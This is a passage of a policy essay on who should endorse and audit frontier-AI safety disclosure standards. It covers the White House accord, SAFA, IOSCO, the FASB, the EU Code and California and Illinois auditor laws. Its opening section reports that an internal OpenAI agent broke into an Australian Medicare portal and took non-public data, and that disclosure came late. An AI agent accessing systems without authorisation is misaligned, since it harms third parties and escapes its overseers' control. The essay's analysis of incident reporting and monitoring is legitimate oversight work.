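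In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the company took nearly three months to tell the government. The case is a good test of completeness because documents tabled in parliament on 23 November give most of the dates. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the documents in order.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent hacked into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. It wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed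 patient records or personal information.

The delay therefore has two parts:

- For up to 54 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done.
- For at least 29 more days, it knew and didn't tell the agency.

That makes 83 days by the Australian calendar. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 because it starts from the American date. Government staff, who checked the inbox once a day, found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office did not hear of the incident until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

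On 16 September, six days after its email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, together with six reports. The Medicare incident does not appear to be among them. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons and intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. An auditor who checked whether the incidents in the six reports had occurred might have found every report accurate, even though the most newsworthy case was missing.

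A developer can legitimately delay publishing a case while the victim repairs its systems. But a standard could still require the developer to publish the number of cases it is holding back, without describing them. Readers would then know that the published list was incomplete, and an auditor could check the number against the developer's internal records.

Existing rules would probably not have exposed the gap in time. The breach is unlikely to count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, since there is no sign that it involved death, injury or catastrophic risk. If it had counted, a report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. Under the EU Code, a report on a serious cybersecurity breach would have been due on 17 August, but it is unclear whether the AI Office would have considered this breach serious. Either report would have gone to officials in California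 or Brussels rather than to Services Australia.

Those deadlines also start only when the developer discovers the incident, so neither could have shortened the first 54 days. A developer that searches its logs less often will have fewer incidents to report. A rule that fits this case would cover any unauthorised access to someone else's system, whether or not anyone was hurt. It would require developers to search their logs at set intervals, notify the victim and a regulator within days of discovering an incident, and disclose both when it happened and when they discovered it. An auditor could then check the delay without relying on a parliament to obtain the emails.

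The search itself is hard to check because harmful runs are so rare. Suppose ten incidents are hidden among a billion runs. If an auditor reads a random sample of 100,000, the chance that it contains any of the ten is about one in a thousand. It would be better to test the developer's search tool by planting artificial incidents in the logs. If the tool finds 45 out of 50, the auditor has a rough idea of what share of real incidents it misses, provided the real ones resemble the artificial ones.

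A narrow audit would have missed the Medicare incident, since the agent was internal and a level 1 auditor mostly studies a single system. Later, on 10 November, the Australian government announced mandatory reporting of AI security breaches and independent evaluation of frontier models, under a new regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Whether the reporting rule would cover a similar case will depend on how it defines a breach and when the reporting period begins.

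### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses it, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

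The accord features outside auditing prominently but omits most of what an assurance practitioner needs. Mondaq notes that the accord sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods or duty to publish the results. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so some of these gaps may close.

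The biggest gap is in the criteria. Under the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If it designs a filter to block half of all dangerous requests and the filter blocks half, the company passes. In the terms used by Homewood and colleagues, this is a compliance review, which does not assess the adequacy of the controls.

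Supporters can reasonably reply that detailed rules would soon go out of date, and that getting six rival companies to accept outside auditors at all is an achievement. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions unanswered. But methods can stay flexible without the criteria being secret, because each company could choose its own tests and still publish what its controls are supposed to achieve, who audited them and what the auditor found.

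The accord has no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". One argument is that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, could enforce it anyway. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and it has long treated companies' broken privacy promises as deception. A developer that promised its customers independent audits but never commissioned one might be liable in the same way. The signatories declare in the text that they are "committed to doing this", which is stronger than expressing a hope.

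Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices, and that it is expected to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Those powers would help the FTC obtain unpublished audits. But the investigation followed a series of cybersecurity breaches, and there's no indication that it concerns the accord.

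The argument works best against a company that does nothing. If a signatory hired a friendly consultant for a week, the FTC would have trouble proving that the company had broken its promise, because the accord doesn't define an independent auditor or an adequate assessment. The agency would also have to show that the promise was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. That may be easier to show for a hospital that bought a model because of its safety record than for someone who uses a free chatbot.

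A disclosure standard could make such promises easier to enforce by requiring details. An auditor can check a promise like "We will publish our auditor's name, the level of assurance and the full conclusion by 31 March", and a regulator can prove that a company broke it. Companies have a reason to avoid making such specific promises voluntarily, so an endorsing body should check that the standard requires them.

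## Neutrality: who could act as the endorsing body

An endorsing body must be able to tell a standard setter that its standard isn't good enough, even after years of work. The body is neutral if nobody with a stake in its verdict can dictate that verdict or punish the body for it. A body whose members hold strong views about AI safety can still be neutral in this sense.

Almost every organisation calls itself independent, so outsiders need tests that they can check against budgets, founding documents and past decisions.

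1. Who pays? The companies that report under the standard should not be able to cut the body's income because they dislike a decision.
2. Who appoints? Neither those companies nor the standard setter should choose or dismiss the people who decide, and those people should own no shares in a developer.
3. Did the body write the standard? Anyone who drafted part of it, even as an adviser, should not vote on it.
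4. Can it refuse? The body needs a defined way to say no, and has to be able to survive saying it.
5. Does it publish reasons? Readers should see the finding on each criterion, along with any dissent.
6. Who can appeal? A standard setter will want to challenge a refusal. Users should be able to challenge an approval, because the standard setter certainly won't.

The refusal test is hardest to apply to a new body, which hasn't yet had a chance to refuse anything. A charity founded to promote one standard might be formally free to reject it, but doing so would leave the charity without a purpose.

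### Neutrality is not expertise

A body can pass all six tests and still judge badly if its members have no experience testing models. Suppose three retired judges with no ties to the industry review a standard that requires developers to test the final version of every model for biological risk. They approve the clause because it is clear and covers every model. An experienced evaluator would ask whether developers must also test the model with its safeguards switched off, because a low score on the final version may show only that a filter works.

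Organisations that test frontier models have the opposite problem, because they depend on developers for access and would get more work from a standard that required outside testing. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

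An assessor who hopes a company will grant deeper access next year has a reason not to anger it now. There is no sign that any of the four has held back criticism. But an endorsing body made up of such organisations would be vulnerable on the first test even if no developer paid it anything, because they value access as much as money.

Governments also struggle to find experts with no ties to the AI industry. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models, lost its director in July 2026 after about three months. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the administration had already replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. Replacing him may have been a reasonable precaution, but a rule against holding shares or judging a former employer might have dealt with the conflict of interest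 without losing the expert.

An endorsing body could separate the people who advise from the people who vote. Experts, including developers' staff, would examine the standard, declare their interests and publish their advice. Members without a stake would then vote, and would have to explain any departure from the advice. Australia plans a similar division for its new rules on frontier AI. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a new regulator would enforce them and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise.

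AI safety institutes are obvious candidates for the endorsing role. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that they are particularly well placed to help write international standards, because they are part of government and employ technical experts. But an institute can't endorse a standard it helped write, and the better its experts are, the more likely the standard setter has already asked for their help.

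### How neutral was IOSCO?

IOSCO's members, mostly public securities regulators, fund it through their contributions, so neither the ISSB nor the companies that would report under ISSB standards could threaten IOSCO's budget. Regulators also run IOSCO. It published its reasons under each attribute, although it seems to have offered no way to appeal.

IOSCO's separation from the ISSB, which wrote the standards, is harder to judge. IOSCO did not write IFRS S1 or S2, but it had called for the new board and commented on its drafts. It also chairs the Monitoring Board, which approves the appointment of the IFRS Foundation's trustees, who appoint the ISSB's members. IOSCO therefore had an indirect say in who wrote the standards it later judged.

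IOSCO's defenders can argue that this was useful engagement. A body that stays silent until a standard is finished can only approve it or reject it and waste several years of other people's work. By publishing what it wanted in 2021, IOSCO gave the ISSB a target, and by commenting on the drafts it could get problems fixed while this was still easy. It was also pushing the text towards the needs of its intended users, and had no commercial reason to accept a weak standard. Having commented on the drafts, it could still judge the final version fairly.

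IOSCO had campaigned for the ISSB, helped to approve the people who appointed its members and said publicly that its work was urgently needed. By July 2023, refusing to endorse the ISSB's standards would have embarrassed both bodies. Governments waiting for a common standard might then have adopted different ones, which IOSCO had spent two years trying to prevent. We would expect a reviewer under that pressure to give the generous verdict of "fully meet", but we would expect the same from a reviewer who had listened to the ISSB's reasons and changed its mind. The verdict alone can't show which explanation is right.

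IOSCO's comments on the ISSB's drafts seem the lesser problem, since anyone can compare what IOSCO asked for with what the ISSB did. The review of governance is harder to defend, because IOSCO relied on what the Monitoring Board told it, and IOSCO chaired that board.

An endorsing body for AI could keep the benefits of early engagement with little loss of neutrality. It would publish every comment it made on a draft and, with its verdict, list what happened to each one. People who had worked with the standard setter would not vote. A separate organisation would examine how the standard setter had treated objections.

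### The American accounting model

In American accounting, by contrast, a public authority approves the standard setter rather than each standard. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes the accounting rules for American companies. Section 108 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 allows the SEC to recognise such a body's rules as "generally accepted" for the purposes of securities law if the body meets several criteria.

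- It is a private entity whose trustees serve in the public interest.
- Most of the trustees do not work for an accounting firm that audits listed companies, and have not done so in the previous two years.
- It gets its money in the way the Act lays down.
- It has procedures for considering changes promptly, by majority vote, when new accounting problems or business practices appear.
- It considers whether its standards are up to date, and how far they should converge with international ones.

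The SEC must also find that the body can make financial reports more accurate and effective and protect investors better. In 2003 the SEC concluded that the FASB met these conditions.

Much of this would transfer to AI. The rule on trustees defines "independent" in a way that anyone can check against a CV. However, it excludes people from accounting firms but not from the companies that report under the standards, and that gap matters more in AI. An AI version would have to cover both developers and the firms that audit them. It would also need a rule about shares, because someone who left a developer three years ago would pass a two-year test but may still own several million dollars' worth of its shares.

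Before 2002 the FASB depended partly on voluntary contributions from accounting firms and companies. Section 109 of the Act replaced these with a compulsory levy on listed companies, each of which pays in proportion to its market value:

company's share = company's average market value ÷ total market value of all companies that pay

If the levy raises $40 million in a year and a company accounts for 3% of the total market value, it must pay $1.2 million, even if it objects to the FASB's latest rule. The SEC reviews the size of the levy each year.

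A levy on frontier developers would be better than donations for the same reason, though it would protect the endorsing body less than the FASB's levy protects the FASB. Thousands of companies pay the FASB's levy, while an AI levy might fall on a dozen, which could easily lobby against it together. Market value would be a poor basis for the levy, since some developers are private and others belong to companies that make most of their money elsewhere. Computing power used for training might be fairer.

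The levy does not protect the FASB from political pressure. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of a House subcommittee pressed the FASB's chairman to relax the rules on how banks valued troubled assets, and threatened to legislate if he didn't. The FASB eased its guidance about three weeks later. The change may have been right, but the FASB made it in a hurry despite its secure funding.

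IOSCO reviewed two finished texts, whereas the SEC recognized the FASB as a standard setter in 2003 and does not have to repeat that decision whenever the FASB changes a rule. Recognizing the standard setter would be convenient in AI, where a standard might need revising every few months, but a bad revision would be endorsed without review. An endorsing body could combine the two approaches by approving the standard setter's procedures for several years and reviewing each major revision of the text.

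### A watchdog like FINRA or an agency like the FAA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a new American standards body for frontier AI. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation supervised by the SEC and funded by the stockbrokers it regulates.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the body decide which models count as frontier models, using benchmarks it updates regularly, and develop tests for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers. Industry would probably provide most of the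 money, because expert staff and large-scale testing are expensive.

The board is the main safeguard in this plan, but accounts of its membership differ. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), which includes an interview with Hassabis, describes a "majority-independent board" of eminent experts, along with industry, government and open-source representatives. In his essay, Hassabis promises only that the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives, and he does not explain who would appoint them.

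A board of 13 with seven independent members would lose its independent majority if just one of the seven were a professor whose laboratory relied on free computing power from a developer. The founding documents would therefore have to define independence at least as strictly as Sarbanes-Oxley does, and the definition should preferably cover grants, shares and access as well as jobs.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether aircraft are fit to fly. In June 2026 he called for qualified third parties to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The government could then block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risks. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge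 on regulations* (2026), the main difference between the two plans is whether government should be the sole final referee. Amodei's agency could block releases from its first day, while Hassabis's body would start with voluntary testing.

A publicly funded agency would be independent of the companies but not of politicians. According to Axios, an export-control order in June 2026 froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established rules. Even if the order was justified, a body that can act like that does badly on giving reasons and hearing appeals. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) addresses part of this problem in its plan for a federal regulator. The government could use emergency powers when existing standards were inadequate for a threat, but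 the courts would promptly review its actions.

A federal agency might also be an awkward judge of state laws. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would write SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois into federal law and then override the states. If Washington adopted such a plan, a federal agency assessing SB 53 would be reviewing a law that its own government wanted to replace.

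Both proposals are for organisations that would decide how to test models and whether companies may release them, rather than for an endorsing body. Either organisation could judge a disclosure standard written by someone else, but it might also write its own, which it could not endorse neutrally.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Hassabis plan has since moved away from government. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on his idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or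 early in 2027. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

In early December 2026, SAFA still appeared to be a plan. A news aggregator reported in October that it had launched, but neither the three companies nor any major news organisation seems to have confirmed this.

The companies originally wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of The Information's report, says that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

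SAFA's planned work includes rules for reporting safety and security incidents, so it may well write a disclosure standard. It would also support outside testing before release, specify what the companies' voluntary safety commitments require in practice, and accredit auditors. The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, and some members doubt that CAISI has the resources to do so.

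SAFA's plan to accredit auditors could compound a conflict of interest. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the six signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Three of them are SAFA's founders. Under the plan, those three would choose and pay their own auditors while also running the organisation that decides who is qualified to audit.

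People under discussion for senior posts include Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano are possible scientific advisers. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI, which shows how small the pool of experts is. 李 notes that the working group has not approached everyone on the list. Respected leaders could make SAFA more independent than its origins suggest, particularly if the companies couldn't dismiss them. But SAFA would still write its own standards, and someone else would have to endorse them.

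The Appia Foundation plans to work at a different stage, turning standards into criteria for assessment. Suppose a standard requires "adequate" testing for biological risk, and such a foundation interprets this as at least 40 hours of testing by experts on the final version of the model. Assessors would then be applying the foundation's judgement as well as the standard setter's, so the foundation would count as a co-author and could not be the endorsing body. It could still give the endorsing body very good evidence. For example, if its staff found a clause too vague to turn into criteria, that would be a strong sign that the clause wasn't assurable.

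### Cartels, moats and self-policing

Some competitors and regulators suspect that shared safety standards would mostly protect the companies that write them. In September 2026, the head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, and said the dispute was over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere has its own interest in the dispute, since its safety framework came last in SaferAI's 2025 ratings, but its complaint could still be right.

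FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson raised a similar concern after Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could coordinate on safety. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that people could see this as "moat digging". The term here means supporting rules that a company can easily afford to follow and its rivals can't.

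SAFA could unintentionally protect its founders from competition. If its incident rules assumed monitoring software that only the three founders owned, every other developer would have to buy the software or build its own. 李 reports a worry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and leave competitors, especially open-source developers, with little say in the standards. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to face assessment in the first round, though they could later if their models became capable enough.

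Hassabis's proposal partly addresses this concern by exempting models behind the frontier, letting any organisation qualify as a frontier developer if it builds a capable enough model, and giving open-source developers seats on the board. Amodei asked only for a narrow waiver. These measures would help start-ups more than they would help the next-largest rivals, who would have to follow rules written by the companies they are trying to catch.

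The objection is weaker for disclosure than for a licence to release models. Having to publish test results doesn't stop a rival from selling its product, as failing a compulsory test would. An endorsing body also doesn't need an antitrust waiver, because it reads a public text and doesn't ask competitors to agree on anything. It could reduce the danger by refusing to endorse a standard if a company outside the founding group couldn't comply at a reasonable cost.

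The complaint about self-policing is harder to answer because of FINRA's record. Kahn describes whistleblowers' accusations that it did little about problem brokers at large firms. A former head of enforcement there has said that some big firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none, while the consultancy SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms on securities cases, so it may be inclined to find fault, and one year is a short time to judge by. Still, an endorsing body with a similar record would look much like one that can't refuse an endorsement.

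Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wants independent audits of compliance and a clear timetable for making the rules mandatory. Similarly, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that the G7 accept the offer AI executives made in June, provided that governments and civil society help write the standards and that the standards are enforceable.

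Supporters of self-regulation reply that the alternative may be no regulation at all. The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected a licensing regime, and Kahn thinks an industry-funded body may be the closest thing to regulation the United States gets under it. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, preferred the idea to direct government regulation. Companies also know the technology best and can pay for the body. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

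These are fair arguments for letting companies help write and pay for a standard, but not for letting them pay for its endorsement. Hassabis wants industry money because testing frontier models takes a lot of computing power, whereas an endorsing body would mostly read documents, question experts and try out sample reports. Twenty staff at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year, which foundations or a few governments could afford. The saving from taking that money from developers would not be worth the conflict of interest, since developers have the most to gain from a lenient verdict. Credit-rating agencies, which earn fees from the companies whose debt they rate, are a well-known example of this conflict.

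### The designs compared

Existing public bodies do not solve the problem by themselves. The European Commission and the AI Board, for example, have confirmed the EU Code as adequate, but they have a stake in its success. A small panel created for the purpose could do better on the six tests. Groups of users, such as investors, consumer organisations and public-health bodies, would each appoint members for a single fixed term. Multi-year grants or a levy would fund the panel. Experts would advise but not vote, and a second panel would have to answer any reasoned appeal in writing.

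Such a panel would start with no reputation and no regulators among its members, so governments and companies could ignore it in a way they couldn't ignore IOSCO. The last row of the table lists it as a hypothetical design.

| Design | Who pays | Who appoints | Separate from the writer? | Can it refuse? | Published reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOSCO's 2023 review of the ISSB standards | Its members, mostly regulators | Its members | Partly: it commented on drafts and chairs the board that oversees the ISSB's parent | Yes, but at a high cost to its own project | Yes, for each attribute | None apparent |
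| SEC recognition of the FASB | The government pays for the SEC; listed companies pay for the FASB by levy | The president, with the Senate's consent, appoints the SEC's commissioners | Yes, though the SEC also supervises the FASB | Yes | Yes | Possibly through the courts |
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly industry | Not specified | No, for any standard it writes | It could eventually fail models; it is unlikely to reject its own standard | Not specified | Not specified |
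| Federal agency, as Amodei prefers | Presumably taxpayers | Government | Only if somebody else writes the standard | Yes, if politicians allow it | Depends on the law | Probably the courts |
| SAFA, as planned | Presumably its founders | The companies' working group is considering candidates | No | Enforcement powers not set out | Not set out | Not set out |
| Panel created for the purpose (hypothetical) | Long grants or a levy | Groups of users | Yes | Yes | Yes, with dissents | A second panel, open to users |

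## Recognition in law: what official approval changes

Even a neutral panel can only offer an opinion, which companies and courts are free to ignore. Official recognition gives a standard, or a body, legal effect, and so takes away some of that freedom. How much it takes away depends on the effect officials choose.

### From a recommendation to a duty

Suppose a group of scientists writes a standard for reporting tests of biological risk, and a state government likes it. The government could do any of five things, listed from weakest to strongest.

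1. Recommend it. Officials urge developers to use the standard, but a developer that ignores them loses nothing in law.
2. Let it count as evidence of good practice. If somebody sues a developer, the court may consider whether the developer followed the standard, along with everything else.
3. Accept it in place of another report. A developer that already reports under the standard doesn't have to write a second report for the state.
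4. Presume compliance. The state assumes that a developer following the standard has met its legal duty, and anyone who disagrees has to prove it.
5. Require it. Every developer the law covers must use the standard, and a regulator can punish those that don't.

A presumption is more valuable to a developer than a duty, the most forceful option, because it can protect the company from regulators and from people it has injured. A duty may offer no such protection. The duties in Illinois's new law, for example, add to those in other laws, and people harmed by a company that obeyed it keep whatever rights they already had.

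Officials also need better evidence for some of these options than for others. Recommending a poor standard wastes some of developers' time, but presuming that everyone who follows it has complied with the law may defeat a lawsuit that deserved to succeed.

### How the EU judged its Code adequate

Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, requires the AI Office and the AI Board to assess whether a code of practice covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. They must also publish their view of its adequacy and keep monitoring whether it achieves its objectives. Article 53 deals mainly with documentation and copyright. Article 55 adds duties for models that pose systemic risk, including evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

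The Commission, which includes the AI Office, published its opinion on 1 August 2025. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, it found that the Code met the requirements of both articles. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code* reports that the Commission reviewed twelve commitments in three chapters, a form for documenting models, and appendices on identifying, testing and reducing systemic risk. The Commission connected these to particular duties in the Act, such as reporting serious incidents, and left the Board to publish a separate assessment.

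Coverage is a modest test. A code that said only that signatories "will report serious incidents promptly" would arguably cover the duty to report them, but a reader couldn't tell whether a report was late. The actual Code goes further than coverage requires on incidents, because it sets deadlines in days, but it may not do so on risk frameworks. The law firm Paul, Weiss observes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the final version had been "stripped back" and relied more on general principles, leaving it unclear what a framework should contain. An assessor who asked only whether the Code deals with risk frameworks would have no reason to mark it down for this vagueness.

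The assessors, the AI Office and the Board, were only partly separate from the drafting. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits 13 independent experts with writing the Code. But *European Union Publishes Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports that the AI Office facilitated the process and that the participants included representatives of the member states. The Board is also made up of member states' representatives.

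They were also short of time. The Commission received the final Code on 10 July, about two months late, and published its opinion 22 days later, one day before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The Commission could legally have rejected the Code, since the Act would then have let it issue common rules of its own. But a rejection would have left companies with new duties and no agreed way of meeting them. The timing made it hard to reject the Code, though this doesn't show that the finding was wrong.

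### What signatories gain

Lawyers and officials describe the benefit of signing the Code differently. According to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty than companies get by showing compliance in other ways. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* warns that the Code does not provide legal certainty, because following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

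Both can be right. A signatory can use the Code to show what it did, whereas a company that stays out must work out its own way of proving compliance, as Agence Europe's *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled in extremis by European Commission* points out. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. The regulator may still find that a signatory broke the law. In the list above, the Code falls between evidence of good practice and a presumption.

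Regulators must presume that a developer complies with the Act if it follows a harmonised standard, to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question. European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request, and the presumption applies once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Code is meant to fill the gap until a harmonised standard is available.

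Suppose a developer tests a model with ten novices and the AI Office thinks it should have used fifty. Under the Code, the developer could point to the commitments it had followed and argue that ten were enough. If a harmonised standard specified ten, the AI Office would have to rebut the presumption that the developer had complied before it could impose a penalty, even if ten was too few.

The Act also allows the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity" across the Union through an implementing act, a formal legal measure that a committee of member states votes on. The 2025 opinion was not an implementing act. It is also not obvious that "general validity" would make a voluntary code binding on companies that never signed it.

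Withdrawal of approval is the least developed part of the scheme. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission can then remove its reference from the Official Journal. Article 56 has no equivalent procedure for challenging and withdrawing a finding that a code is adequate. The AI Office and the Board could publish a less favourable assessment after their regular monitoring, but no outside party can require them to.

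### When a state accepts a federal rule

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal document on incident reporting only if the document's reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's and its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, according to the text published by the legal database Counsel Stack. The document does not have to require anyone to report to California.

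A developer that has chosen the federal route can later reverse that choice. The office must revoke its acceptance if the federal document stops meeting the conditions. This is the clearest withdrawal rule in any of the schemes here, because it gives officials no discretion.

The clause covers guidance documents as well as laws, so it can have the odd effect of making voluntary federal guidance binding on developers that opt in. Suppose a federal agency publishes voluntary guidance asking developers to report incidents within ten days, and California accepts it. A developer that opts in and reports on the twelfth day has broken state law, though it has broken no federal law and would have met California's own 15-day limit.

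Illinois has a similar clause, but there the federal document must also require independent audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting, and those audits must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that meets the federal requirements then counts as complying with the whole Illinois act, while in California it would count as complying only with the section on incidents.

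If Congress copied the states' rules on incidents, added yearly audits, and kept every document confidential, California could accept the federal rules for incident reports and still require developers to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports. If Illinois accepted the federal rules, developers might no longer have to publish either document there. The state's emergency management agency could refuse, because the federal law must also aim to deal with catastrophic risk "in ways that are substantially equivalent" to the Illinois act, and secret frameworks arguably don't. But the outcome would depend on how officials and judges read a few words. It would have been safer to compare the rules duty by duty and excuse developers only from the duties that the federal law matches.

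Even under California's narrower clause, the state's annual summary of incidents may leave out reports that go to the federal government if nobody forwards them. An endorsing body should therefore ask who can no longer see the information when one report replaces another.

### Two lists of auditors and a compulsory audit

On 9 September 2026 California's governor approved SB 813, which gives official status to AI auditors. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set out how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization". The agency must consider an applicant's skill in assessing risk, its technical staff, how it handles conflicts of interest, and its independence from the companies it assesses. A company may pay its auditor at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. The procedures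 for suspending or ending an auditor's status must take account of factors including misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

Nobody has to hire one of these organisations. The benefit to developers is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A judge or jury can give a clean audit some weight, and can also ask why the auditor missed the problem. The provision refers to the standard, not the auditor, so the agency's choice of standards could matter in court as much as its choice of auditors.

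A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. According to the text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the AI controls that companies need to comply with California law. To register, an auditor supplies information such as its certifications, the standards it applies and a description of its services. The law doesn't require the state to test an auditor's competence, although registered auditors must staff each audit competently. They must also report what they could not examine and keep their evidence for ten years, and they may not audit systems they helped to build.

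The rule against auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. Earlier versions barred this for 12 months after the audit, while the enacted law bars it only during the audit. An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and apply for a job at the company soon afterwards. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the law, after written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. Accountants in good standing go before their own licensing board instead.

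California requires the agency to state on its website that registration isn't a recommendation of the auditor, and that its published criteria for verification organisations aren't an endorsement of any AI system. These disclaimers are right, but "registered with the State of California" will still look impressive on a sales brochure, and auditors must display their registration number in advertisements.

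Illinois took the opposite route with an act its governor signed on 6 July 2026, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini calls the first American state AI law to require independent audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who know frontier safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

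So California will have two lists of auditors but won't require frontier developers to use them, while Illinois will require audits without keeping a list. Illinois developers could hire from California's lists, which would help if the California agency is strict. Ziosi argues that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, and the Illinois requirement may create enough demand for audits to fund that.

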